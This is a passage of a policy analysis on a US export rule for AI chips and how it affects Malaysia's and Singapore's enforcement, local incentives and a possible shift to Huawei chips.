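Supporters of the November rule can argue that American pressure improves local controls. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act days before its prime minister went to Washington for a nuclear security summit. The 2025 permit came a few months after the then trade minister said the United States had asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips. It also came days after reports that Washington was drafting limits on sales to Malaysia and Thailand. In November 2026, Wong spoke of an enforcement mechanism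 eight days after BIS announced its rule.

The timing suggests that the November rule influenced these governments, but they had other reasons to act. Singapore opened its investigation long before the rule, and the two countries were already discussing Megaspeed because of the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. The threat of controls may also be more effective than the controls themselves, because a government has a strong reason to tighten its laws if that could spare its companies a license requirement. It has less to gain once they need licenses anyway.

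A clear way off the list would restore that incentive. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion, but its summary does not say what a country must do to be removed. The 2024 exemption for Japan and the Netherlands was more useful, because other governments could see that adopting similar controls might earn them one too. For Singapore, similar controls might mean requiring permits for large rentals to Chinese companies. That would be a big change, since Singapore has so far avoided enforcing unilateral controls.

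The rule could instead make governments less willing to help. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule's exemption for American companies creates a two-tier market in Singapore. If local companies suspect that the rule is partly meant to help American business, their government will find it harder to defend sharing customs records with Washington.

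Opponents also warn that countries will turn to Chinese technology, and there is some evidence for this from Malaysia. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that a national AI project would use Huawei's Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the remarks within a day or so. The episode suggests that Malaysia sees Huawei as an option but does not want to offend the United States. Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's, and Chinese demand leaves few for export.

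Data centers with mostly Chinese customers are the most likely to switch to Huawei chips, because they will find it hardest to get American licenses. The United States may not mind much, since it wanted to keep those customers off the best American chips, though it would no longer be able to see what they were doing. It would be worse for the United States if a Malaysian bank or university with no Chinese customers also bought Huawei chips because it was tired of waiting for a license.
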